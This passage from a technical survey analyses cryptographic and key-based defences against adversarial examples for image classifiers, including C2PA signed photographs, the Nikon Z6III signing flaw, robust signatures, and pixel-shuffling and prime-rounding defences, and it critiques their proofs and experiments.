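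| Tramèr, classifier | attacker: half that budget | any input within the budget gets a wrong label | no | none |
| Gluch and Goldwasser, detection | both: polynomial time and limited samples | f makes too many errors on an unflagged batch | whole batch | none for classification |
| Gluch and Goldwasser, mitigation | both: polynomial time and limited samples | the new answers to an unflagged batch contain too many errors | whole batch | the three tools above, for the generative task |
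| Głuch and colleagues, defence | attacker: size T; defender: size T² | f makes too many errors on an unflagged batch | whole batch | none for the three-way result |

Construction 7 needs a perturbation budget, which the last three models drop. Without one, an attacker can sign an adversarial example with a new key pair. The signatures therefore protect only inputs that someone else has already signed, and only while the attacker has to keep the adversarial example close to the signed input.

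## Whether real inputs can be signed

The main objection to the signature defence is that Construction 7 authenticates the input but leaves the classifier h unchanged. If an attacker changes 20 pixels of a signed picture, h still mislabels the result, though a person would recognise it at once. The signature check only withholds the wrong answer. Photographs, sounds and texts also do not come with signatures, so the theorem applies only where somebody has already signed every input.

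Garg and colleagues reply that they prove only that hardness can help with some task and leave practical problems such as image classification open. The construction's practical value depends on whether someone can sign real inputs before an attacker reaches them.

### Who signs, and which keys count

Nobody certifies the keys in Construction 7. An attacker who can replace a whole file can also replace the key, so a real system needs another way to verify that a key is trustworthy.

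Content Credentials are an existing system of this kind. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a body hosted by the Linux Foundation. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes what happens when a camera that supports the standard takes a picture:

1. The camera collects statements about itself and the picture, including a thumbnail and cryptographic hashes of the picture.
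2. It lists these statements in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
3. It embeds the statements, the claim and the signature in the image file. Together they form a manifest.

A validator, the program that checks the file, verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the picture. It then checks the signer against C2PA's trust list of certificate authorities, the organisations that confirm which key belongs to which signer. According to C2PA (2025), any authority that meets its certificate policy can join the list. A separate list covers authorities that issue trusted timestamps, which help a validator determine whether the signer's certificate was still valid at the time of signing.

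C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes "valid" credentials, which are intact, from "trusted" credentials, which are intact and come from a signer on the trust list. An attacker who alters a picture and signs it with a key they made themselves can get a "valid" result, so a classifier that relies on signatures has to require a "trusted" one.

With a trust list, the classifier labels only pictures that a listed signer has signed, even if the attacker replaced the entire file. But if there is no limit on perturbations, the attacker can look for natural mistakes. If h mislabels 2% of ordinary photographs, someone with a listed camera needs to take about 50, on average, to find one that h gets wrong, and that photograph will have a genuine signature.

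The signing key must also stay secret inside a device the attacker may own. The Shostack + Friends Blog notes that C2PA's threat model assumes attackers have no access to private keys. To support this assumption, C2PA's product-testing programme has two security levels, with a path towards hardware protection. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

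### What to do with unsigned inputs

Few products have passed C2PA's tests. The programme began in June 2025, and by 14 May 2026 it had approved 54 products from 31 companies, while over 120 more companies had expressed interest. Other products can implement the standard without passing the tests, but validators may not recognise their signatures. In May 2026, Canon (2026) began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates and timestamps for two of its camera models.

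A classifier that receives pictures from the public will therefore see many unsigned ones. If it rejects them, every unsigned genuine picture counts as an error under the rules of the robustness game. Let u be the share of genuine inputs that arrive unsigned, and suppose h has the same error rate α on signed and unsigned inputs. The ordinary risk is then

u + (1 − u)·α.

With u = 90% and α = 2%, it is 90.2%.

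The classifier could instead pass unsigned pictures to h. An attacker would then delete the manifest, change 20 pixels and submit the result as an unsigned picture. Deleting the manifest leaves the visible picture unchanged. If attackers beat h in 95% of games, they would beat the combined system about as often, so the signatures would not help.

C2PA advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, which suits a human reader better than an automatic classifier. An operator could send unsigned pictures to a person for review, but if 90% of pictures are unsigned, that person would have to review most of them. The defence fits best where one organisation controls both the cameras and the classifier, such as a factory inspecting its own parts. There u can be close to zero, and the operator can investigate every rejection.

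### A camera that signed a generated picture

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his method. He photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" using a second Z6III with signing switched off. He then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used its multiple-exposure mode, which can take an existing raw file as the first exposure. That camera signed the resulting image.

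Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and inserted the data into a file from the camera that lacked signing. The other camera then signed an exact digital copy of the generated picture.

Horshack got a genuine signature on a picture of his choice without extracting the key, which the unforgeability game allows. The proof for Construction 7 also requires the signer to sign only unaltered draws from the distribution, and the multiple-exposure mode broke that condition. An attacker could have used the same method to get a signature on an adversarial example.

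Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued, but cameras that stayed disconnected from its online service could still sign pictures. The available validators did not check for revocation by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed validation.

Revocation also affected honest users. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid proof of origin. A classifier that required trusted signatures would have had to either accept Horshack's pictures or reject every genuine picture signed with those certificates.

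### Changes to the scene itself

A camera can work perfectly and still sign an adversarial example if the attacker changes the scene before the sensor reads it. Suppose a patterned sticker on a stop sign makes h classify it as a speed limit sign. The camera signs an accurate photograph of the sign with its sticker, and the signature is valid because no one has altered the pixels.

This attack falls outside the robustness game, in which the attacker receives an input that someone has already signed. Here the attacker acts before the input is signed. Better key storage or certificate checking would not help, because every part of the signing process works as intended.

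An attacker can also display a digital picture on a screen and photograph the screen with a signing camera. The photograph differs somewhat from the original file, so adversarial changes to the pixels would have to survive the screen, the lens and the sensor. A defence called *Scoop* aims to detect such photographs by comparing the distances measured by a time-of-flight sensor with those a program estimates from the picture. If the picture is a street scene on a television, the program estimates a wide range of distances, but the sensor measures a flat surface. This check is unlikely to catch the sticker, because a flat sticker on a flat sign has the expected depth.

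### Compression, cropping and forced rejections

Changes after signing cause the opposite problem, because any change to the signed data, however harmless, invalidates an ordinary signature. If a messaging service compresses a photograph, many pixel values shift slightly and the hash in the manifest no longer matches. Cropping the photograph to a face has the same effect. Many programs also discard the manifest, so C2PA warns users against taking screenshots or re-exporting files.

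To handle edits, the standard lets editing software add a new signed manifest that records the change and preserves the earlier history. Whoever runs the classifier must then trust the editing software as well as the camera. An attacker could open a signed photograph in such a program, paste in adversarial pixels and export a file with trusted credentials and an accurate record that someone edited it. The specification leaves others to judge whether a given history is good or bad. A classifier that rejected all edited files would stop this attack, but it would also reject harmless crops.

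Because changing a single bit of a signed input invalidates its signature, an attacker can also easily stop the system from working. Suppose a newspaper's classifier sorts incoming photographs and rejects any without a valid signature. Someone who controls a server that relays the photographs can flip one bit in each, and the classifier will reject them all. This takes no knowledge of h and almost no computation. The newspaper is left with no sorted photographs, even though the attacker loses every robustness game.

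A stricter definition could count forced rejections as wins for the attacker. Construction 7 would then have an adversarial risk of 1 with a budget of one bit, because flipping any bit of the image invalidates the signature, except with negligible probability.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Signatures can be designed to tolerate small changes to a message. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) define a robust signature as one that stays valid on every message close to the signed one, while no bounded attacker can produce a valid signature for a message far from all signed ones. They developed it to watermark text from language models. Their method splits the text into blocks and hides in each block a signature on the previous one. With an ordinary signature, changing one bit of a signed block would destroy the watermark.

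The construction uses a property-preserving hash function, written here as H. From H(x) and H(x′) alone, anyone can work out whether x and x′ differ in at most r bits, even if an attacker chose both after seeing H. Signing and verification work as follows:

- To sign x, compute z = H(x) and make an ordinary signature τ on z. The robust signature is the pair σ = (z, τ).
- To verify x′ with σ, check that τ is a valid signature on z, then compare z with H(x′) to see whether x′ is within r changes of the signed message.

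In the proof, an attacker gets a distant message accepted. If the signer never issued σ, the attacker has forged an ordinary signature. If the signer did issue it, the attacker has found two distant messages that H classifies as close. Under the assumptions, either case has only negligible probability. The ordinary scheme must be strongly unforgeable because, in the first case, the attacker may have made a new signature on a hash that the signer had already signed.

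This tolerance is dangerous for a classifier even if signatures can't be forged, because a signature that stays valid after every small change also stays valid after the ones an attacker chooses. In the earlier worked example, changing 20 of 784 pixels fools h on most images. If the signature is robust with r = 20, an attacker can make those changes and keep the old signature, and the classifier will accept the result.

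The threshold r should therefore be no larger than the number of changes that h itself withstands. The next bound is an inference from the definition, since Lin and colleagues prove their theorems about signatures and watermarks. Let f be Construction 7 with a robust signature in place of the ordinary one. For every budget b small enough to leave the encoded key readable, and with s′ slightly larger than s,

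AdvRisk(f; b, s) ≤ AdvRisk(h; r, s′) + negl(n).

Except with negligible probability, f gives a label only if the altered image is within r changes of the signed one. An attacker who beats f has therefore found an adversarial example for h within r changes.

For example, suppose attackers beat h in 5% of games when they may change 5 pixels, and in 95% when they may change 20. With r = 5, bounded attackers beat f in at most about 5% of games even when they may change 1,000 pixels, because the signature check rejects the large changes and h has to withstand only the small ones. Accidental noise in up to five pixels no longer causes a rejection, but an attacker can still cause one by changing a few more pixels or by damaging the signature, which must arrive intact.

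### Recovering the signed original

Lin and colleagues also define recoverable signatures, which let anyone with the public key, the altered message and the intact signature compute the original message. They prove that every property-preserving hash for Hamming distance makes this recovery possible, provided r is less than half the length of the message. The recovery algorithm repeatedly tests whether a string is within r changes of the original.

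Suppose the signed message is 10110, r is 2, and the verifier receives 11110 with the original signature:

1. Flip the bits of 11110 one after another, keeping each flip, until the test fails. The strings 01110, 00110 and 00010 pass, and 00000 fails.
2. Go back to the last string that passed, 00010. It must differ from the original in exactly two bits, because one more flip took it over the limit.
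3. Flip each bit of 00010 separately. The test passes only for the first and third bits, so these are the two wrong ones.
4. Correct both to get 10110.

For a message of n bits, this takes about 2n tests, whereas trying every possible combination of changes would soon become infeasible.

A classifier could use such a signature to recover the original image x and output h(x), so the attacker's 20 changed pixels would have no effect. If the signer also protects the signature with an error-correcting code, small changes to the signature have no effect either. If the attacker's budget is within all these limits, the risk is at most α + negl(n), and the attacker cannot force a rejection. This use of recoverable signatures is again an inference.

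A recoverable signature would answer the complaint about rejection, but this benefit hardly depends on computational hardness. A signer who may attach error-corrected data can attach an encoded copy of the whole image, which the classifier then decodes and labels. This works even against attackers with unlimited computing power, provided they make no more changes than the code can correct. The main advantage of a recoverable signature is that it is shorter than the copy. Take a CIFAR-10 image, which has 24,576 bits, and let r be 1% of them, or 245. Nearly 2^1,975 possible originals lie within 245 bit changes of a received image. To identify the right one, the signature must contain nearly 2,000 bits, which is still far fewer than a full copy.

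Hamming distance between bits is also a poor measure of similarity for images, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Raising a brightness value from 127 to 128 changes all eight of its bits, from 01111111 to 10000000. Brightening a whole image by one step changes about a quarter of its bits on average, so a signature with a 1% limit would reject a change that nobody can see. The same limit would let an attacker flip the highest bit of 245 values, changing each by 128 steps.

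Lin and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The first is to use hash functions for Euclidean distance, but these rely on a recently proposed assumption and may be impractical for images with 256 brightness levels. The general recovery proof also covers only Hamming distance. The second is to compare images with a neural network that maps similar pictures to nearby points. This would give attackers a new component to fool, and Fairoze and colleagues tested several such networks and easily found pictures that looked different but mapped to nearby points.

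Content Credentials already offer a cruder way to label the original, because a camera's manifest can include a signed thumbnail. If a file has lost its manifest, a validator may find a stored copy of the manifest through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a value computed from the picture that stays similar after small edits. A classifier could then label the thumbnail. But C2PA notes that fingerprint matching is probabilistic and that attackers can sometimes spoof watermarks. Someone who copied the watermark of a signed cat photograph onto a picture of a dog could make the classifier output "cat", the correct label for the thumbnail.

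## Secret keys without a security proof

The signature defence works only if someone signs each picture before an attacker reaches it. Other defences can be used on unsigned pictures because the classifier's operator holds the secret key. The operator transforms each incoming picture with the key, and a network trained on pictures transformed the same way labels the result. This is meant to stop attackers without the key from working out which changes would fool the network, but nobody has proved that working this out is hard.

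### Shuffling pixels with a key

In 2018 Taran and colleagues proposed rearranging all the pixels of an image in a secret order. This worked on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes, but it destroys the local patterns that image networks rely on. AprilPyone and Kiya report in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) that networks trained this way correctly label only 65% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 10% of ImageNet images.

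AprilPyone and Kiya instead shuffle pixels within small blocks, a method they had introduced a few months earlier in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020). It has four steps:

1. Divide the image into blocks, for example of 4 × 4 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a block has 48 values.
2. Use the key to generate one random ordering of the 48 positions.
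3. Rearrange the values in every block according to this ordering.
4. Put the blocks back in their original places and pass the image to the network.

Suppose a greyscale image has blocks of four pixels, and the key moves the first value to third place, the second to first, the third to fourth and the fourth to second. The block (10, 20, 30, 40) becomes (20, 40, 10, 30), and the block (50, 60, 70, 80) becomes (60, 80, 50, 70).

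The usual attacks compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the network's scores, and then push every pixel in the harmful direction. An attacker who assumes the wrong pixel ordering assigns these effects to the wrong pixels. The defence adds no difficulty for an attacker who knows the ordering. Shuffling leaves L-infinity distances unchanged, so this attacker can alter the shuffled image and then undo the shuffle.

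AprilPyone and Kiya also tested two variants. Bit flipping replaces the brightness v with 255 − v at a secret half of the positions in each block. The other variant encrypts the values at those positions, turning each one into a number between 0 and 999.

### What the attackers knew

In these experiments, the attacker knows the algorithm and the network's weights but not the key, and runs each attack with their own key. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 4 × 4 blocks and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last three columns show how often attacks succeeded.

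| Transformation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Gradient attack, random key | Gradient attack after a key search | Attack built on the attacker's own network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% |
| Bit flipping | 93.4% | 4.6% | 77.8% | 1.5% |
| Encryption | 92.3% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

On ImageNet, the transformations reduced accuracy from 73.7% to about 72%, and the gradient attack succeeded on 4% to 7% of images.

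AprilPyone and Kiya compare their method with adversarial training. Under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the network with encryption classified 91.5% of images correctly, compared with 46.4% for a network trained with a fast version of adversarial training. However, adversarial training has no secret, so its attacker could compute exact gradients, while the attacker on the network with encryption had to guess the key.

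The threat model also doesn't let the attacker see any output computed with the correct key, and even the black-box attacks ran with the attacker's own key. This attacker is weaker than the one in the robustness game, who may query the finished classifier.

The restriction is hard to justify for one of the suggested uses, a self-driving car that stores the key. Anyone who can show pictures to the car's classifier and read its answers can use the correct key without knowing it. Black-box attacks on the unprotected CIFAR-10 network succeeded for 80% to 100% of images, but the experiments do not measure how well these attacks work against a protected network that applies its own key.

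### Searching for the key

The 77.8% in the table comes from a simple search. The attacker starts with a random pattern of flipped positions and measures the network's accuracy on 128 labelled images. They then try swapping each pair of entries in the pattern and keep a swap if the accuracy improves. A block of 48 values has 1,128 pairs, so ten rounds take only 11,280 measurements, even though there are about 32 trillion possible patterns.

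The search works because even a partly correct pattern improves accuracy, so the attacker can correct a guess step by step. A secure signature scheme gives a forger no such feedback, because verification rejects a signature made with a nearly correct key.

Pixel shuffling withstood the same search. But an attacker with the weights could also put an adjustable 48 × 48 matrix in front of the network and fit it to labelled images by gradient descent. AprilPyone and Kiya did not report such an attack.

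The number of possible keys is a poor measure of security here. With 16 × 16 blocks, there are about 2⁷⁶³ possible bit-flipping patterns, but a gradient attack with a random key succeeded on 99% of images. With 2 × 2 blocks, the same attack succeeded on fewer than 10%, but there are only 924 patterns, so an attacker with the model's weights could try them all.

### Why failed attacks are weak evidence of hardness

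In the signature defence, a reduction shows that any efficient attack could be used to forge signatures. No reduction is known from a standard hard problem to fooling a network that uses pixel shuffling. Proving that the key is infeasible to recover would not show that the defence is secure, because an attacker may be able to fool the network without the key.

Using a real cipher does not solve this. The encryption variant applies the cipher to single brightness values, so it is equivalent to a table with 256 entries. Securely encrypting the whole image would prevent any network from learning to label it without the decryption key. A key-based transformation has to leave patterns that a network can learn, and attackers may be able to exploit them. The signature construction avoids this conflict because it leaves the image readable and places the cryptography alongside it.

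Without a reduction, the evidence for these defences is that attacks on them have failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that such evidence can be misleading. Seven of the nine recent defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, which made the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Some used processing steps that have no useful gradient, and others made random choices. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

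One of their techniques applies when the processed image looks much like the original. The attacker runs the defence normally but computes the gradient as if the processing step had left the image unchanged. AprilPyone and Kiya reply that this approximation fails against their defence because their transformed images do not resemble the originals. Their reply does not rule out other techniques. Later evaluations have kept finding masked gradients in other defences. For example, a 2024 study found that the apparent robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence came largely from masked gradients.

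Cryptographers also rely on failed attacks as evidence of security, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. But many people have spent decades trying to solve that precisely stated problem, and a reduction lets the evidence from their failures apply to a new scheme. Each new image transformation poses a different problem, which usually only a few people have tried to solve.

### The reply that a key can be replaced

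In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A defence that works only while its design is secret violates this principle, and the defender must replace it once the design is revealed.

AprilPyone and Kiya argue that their defence respects the principle because the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. They cite a guideline that allows a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it.

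This is a good answer to the objection that the defence relies on a secret design, but the key meets neither condition very well. Replacing it means retraining the network, whereas generating a new signing key takes a fraction of a second. AprilPyone and Kiya state that attackers cannot obtain the key from the model, but they found a good enough substitute for the bit-flipping key in their own search. Kerckhoffs's principle also covers only what a designer may keep secret, so a scheme can satisfy it and still be easy to break.

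### Rounding pixels to secret primes

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, use a secret to detect altered images. The secret is a vector with one bit for each colour value, or 3,072 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. Their method, prime quantization, rounds each value x between 0 and 1 as follows:

1. Multiply x by 10ᵏ and round down. With k = 2, the value 0.38 becomes 38.
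2. Find the nearest prime numbers below and above, here 37 and 41.
3. Choose the lower prime if the secret bit is 0 and the upper one if it is 1.
4. Divide by 10ᵏ, which gives 0.37 or 0.41.

The detector then looks up the image's nearest neighbours among reference images twice, once by the features a trained network computes and once by the rounded pixels. An adversarial change should move the image much further in feature space than in pixel space. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which pairs up the members of two groups so that the distances within one group match those within the other as closely as possible. A second classifier decides from six measurements of mismatch whether someone has altered the image.

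The main theorem states that, with high probability, the squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance for a clean image differs from that for its altered version by at least a margin τ. Up to constant factors, the margin is

τ ≈ d·σ²·ε² − R².

Here d is the number of colour values, ε is the L-infinity size of the change, σ describes how strongly the network's features respond to changes, and R is the distance from a clean rounded image to its farthest selected neighbour.

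If the second term is larger than the first, τ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Kaul and colleagues argue that the gap appears in high dimensions because the first term grows with d. But their upper bound on R grows like √d, so R² may grow as fast as the first term.

The theorem also does not establish computational hardness. It places no limit on the attacker's computing power, and a corollary extends the guarantee to any fixed bit vector, so the proof does not depend on keeping the bits secret. The probability in that corollary is taken partly over random perturbations, whereas a real attacker chooses the perturbation.

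One supporting result, that a change no larger than the distance to the nearest prime never alters the rounded value, is false as stated. In the example, that distance is 0.01. If the secret bit is 1, 0.38 rounds to 0.41. Lowering 0.38 by 0.005 gives 0.375, which becomes 37 in the first step. Since 37 is prime, the result is now 0.37.

### How much the secret bits contribute

In tests on CIFAR-10 without an adaptive attacker, the detector correctly classified more than 95% of images as clean or altered for 12 of 13 kinds of attack. The exception was Gaussian blur, at 85.7%.

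Kaul and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows the whole system except the secret bits. This attacker draws many bit vectors at random and searches for a change that fools the classifier but keeps the image's features close to the original in both spaces, on average over these vectors. Detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets.

This attack is probably not the strongest available. It is designed to keep the altered image close to the original, whereas the detector measures the mismatch between two sets of neighbours. An attacker could instead target the detector's six measurements directly. In both reported attacks, the attacker does not know the bits, so there is no comparison with one who does.

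Another experiment in the paper suggests that the secret matters little. Kaul and colleagues varied k from 3 to 8, and the average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7%. Consecutive primes below 10⁸ are never more than 220 apart. At k = 8, the two possible results for a colour value therefore differ by at most 0.0000022, while one brightness step is about 0.0039. An attacker can ignore the bits and still know the rounded image almost exactly, and can also compute gradients as if the rounding step did nothing.

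The paper reports that replacing prime rounding with uniform rounding reduces accuracy from 94% to 62%. This is hard to reconcile with the results at k = 8, where prime rounding barely changes the image. Equally fine uniform rounding would barely change it either, so the uniform version may have been much coarser.

### What secrecy is worth to a defender

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measure the value of a different secret, whether a network has any defence at all. They study transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and submits them to the real one. They argue that these attacks are the most realistic threat, because companies guard their networks' weights and can limit the number of queries.

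The study tested nine attacks on 181 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attackers generally did better when their substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The next table shows the target's average error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, one of the nine attacks.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

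A defender who must announce the choice should use a defended network, and the attacker then causes an error rate of 36.4%. A defender who can keep the choice secret can lower the expected error rate to 36.1% by using an undefended network about 22% of the time, because the attacker can no longer be sure of matching the network in use.

Secrecy helped the defender in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than about one percentage point. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. These figures concern a single yes-or-no choice, so they don't show how much a secret key would help.

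The same data allow a better comparison between key-based and conventional defences, because an attacker who trains a network with the wrong key is also making a transfer attack. Fenaux and colleagues found that 66 conventionally defended CIFAR-10 networks classified an average of 87.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 70.5% under the strongest transfer attack. AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel-shuffling network had an accuracy of about 87% under attack, as implied by the attack's 5.1% success rate in the earlier table.

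The key does seem to block much of the transfer, since the strongest attack built on undefended networks raised the error rate of other undefended networks to 98%. However, the 87% comes from a single attack, while the 70.5% comes from the most damaging of nine, each run with several substitutes. Fenaux and colleagues also found that switching from an undefended to a defended substitute raised the error rate that VNI-FGSM caused on defended CIFAR-10 networks from 15.7% to 29.5%. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes, which made these defences look stronger than they were.
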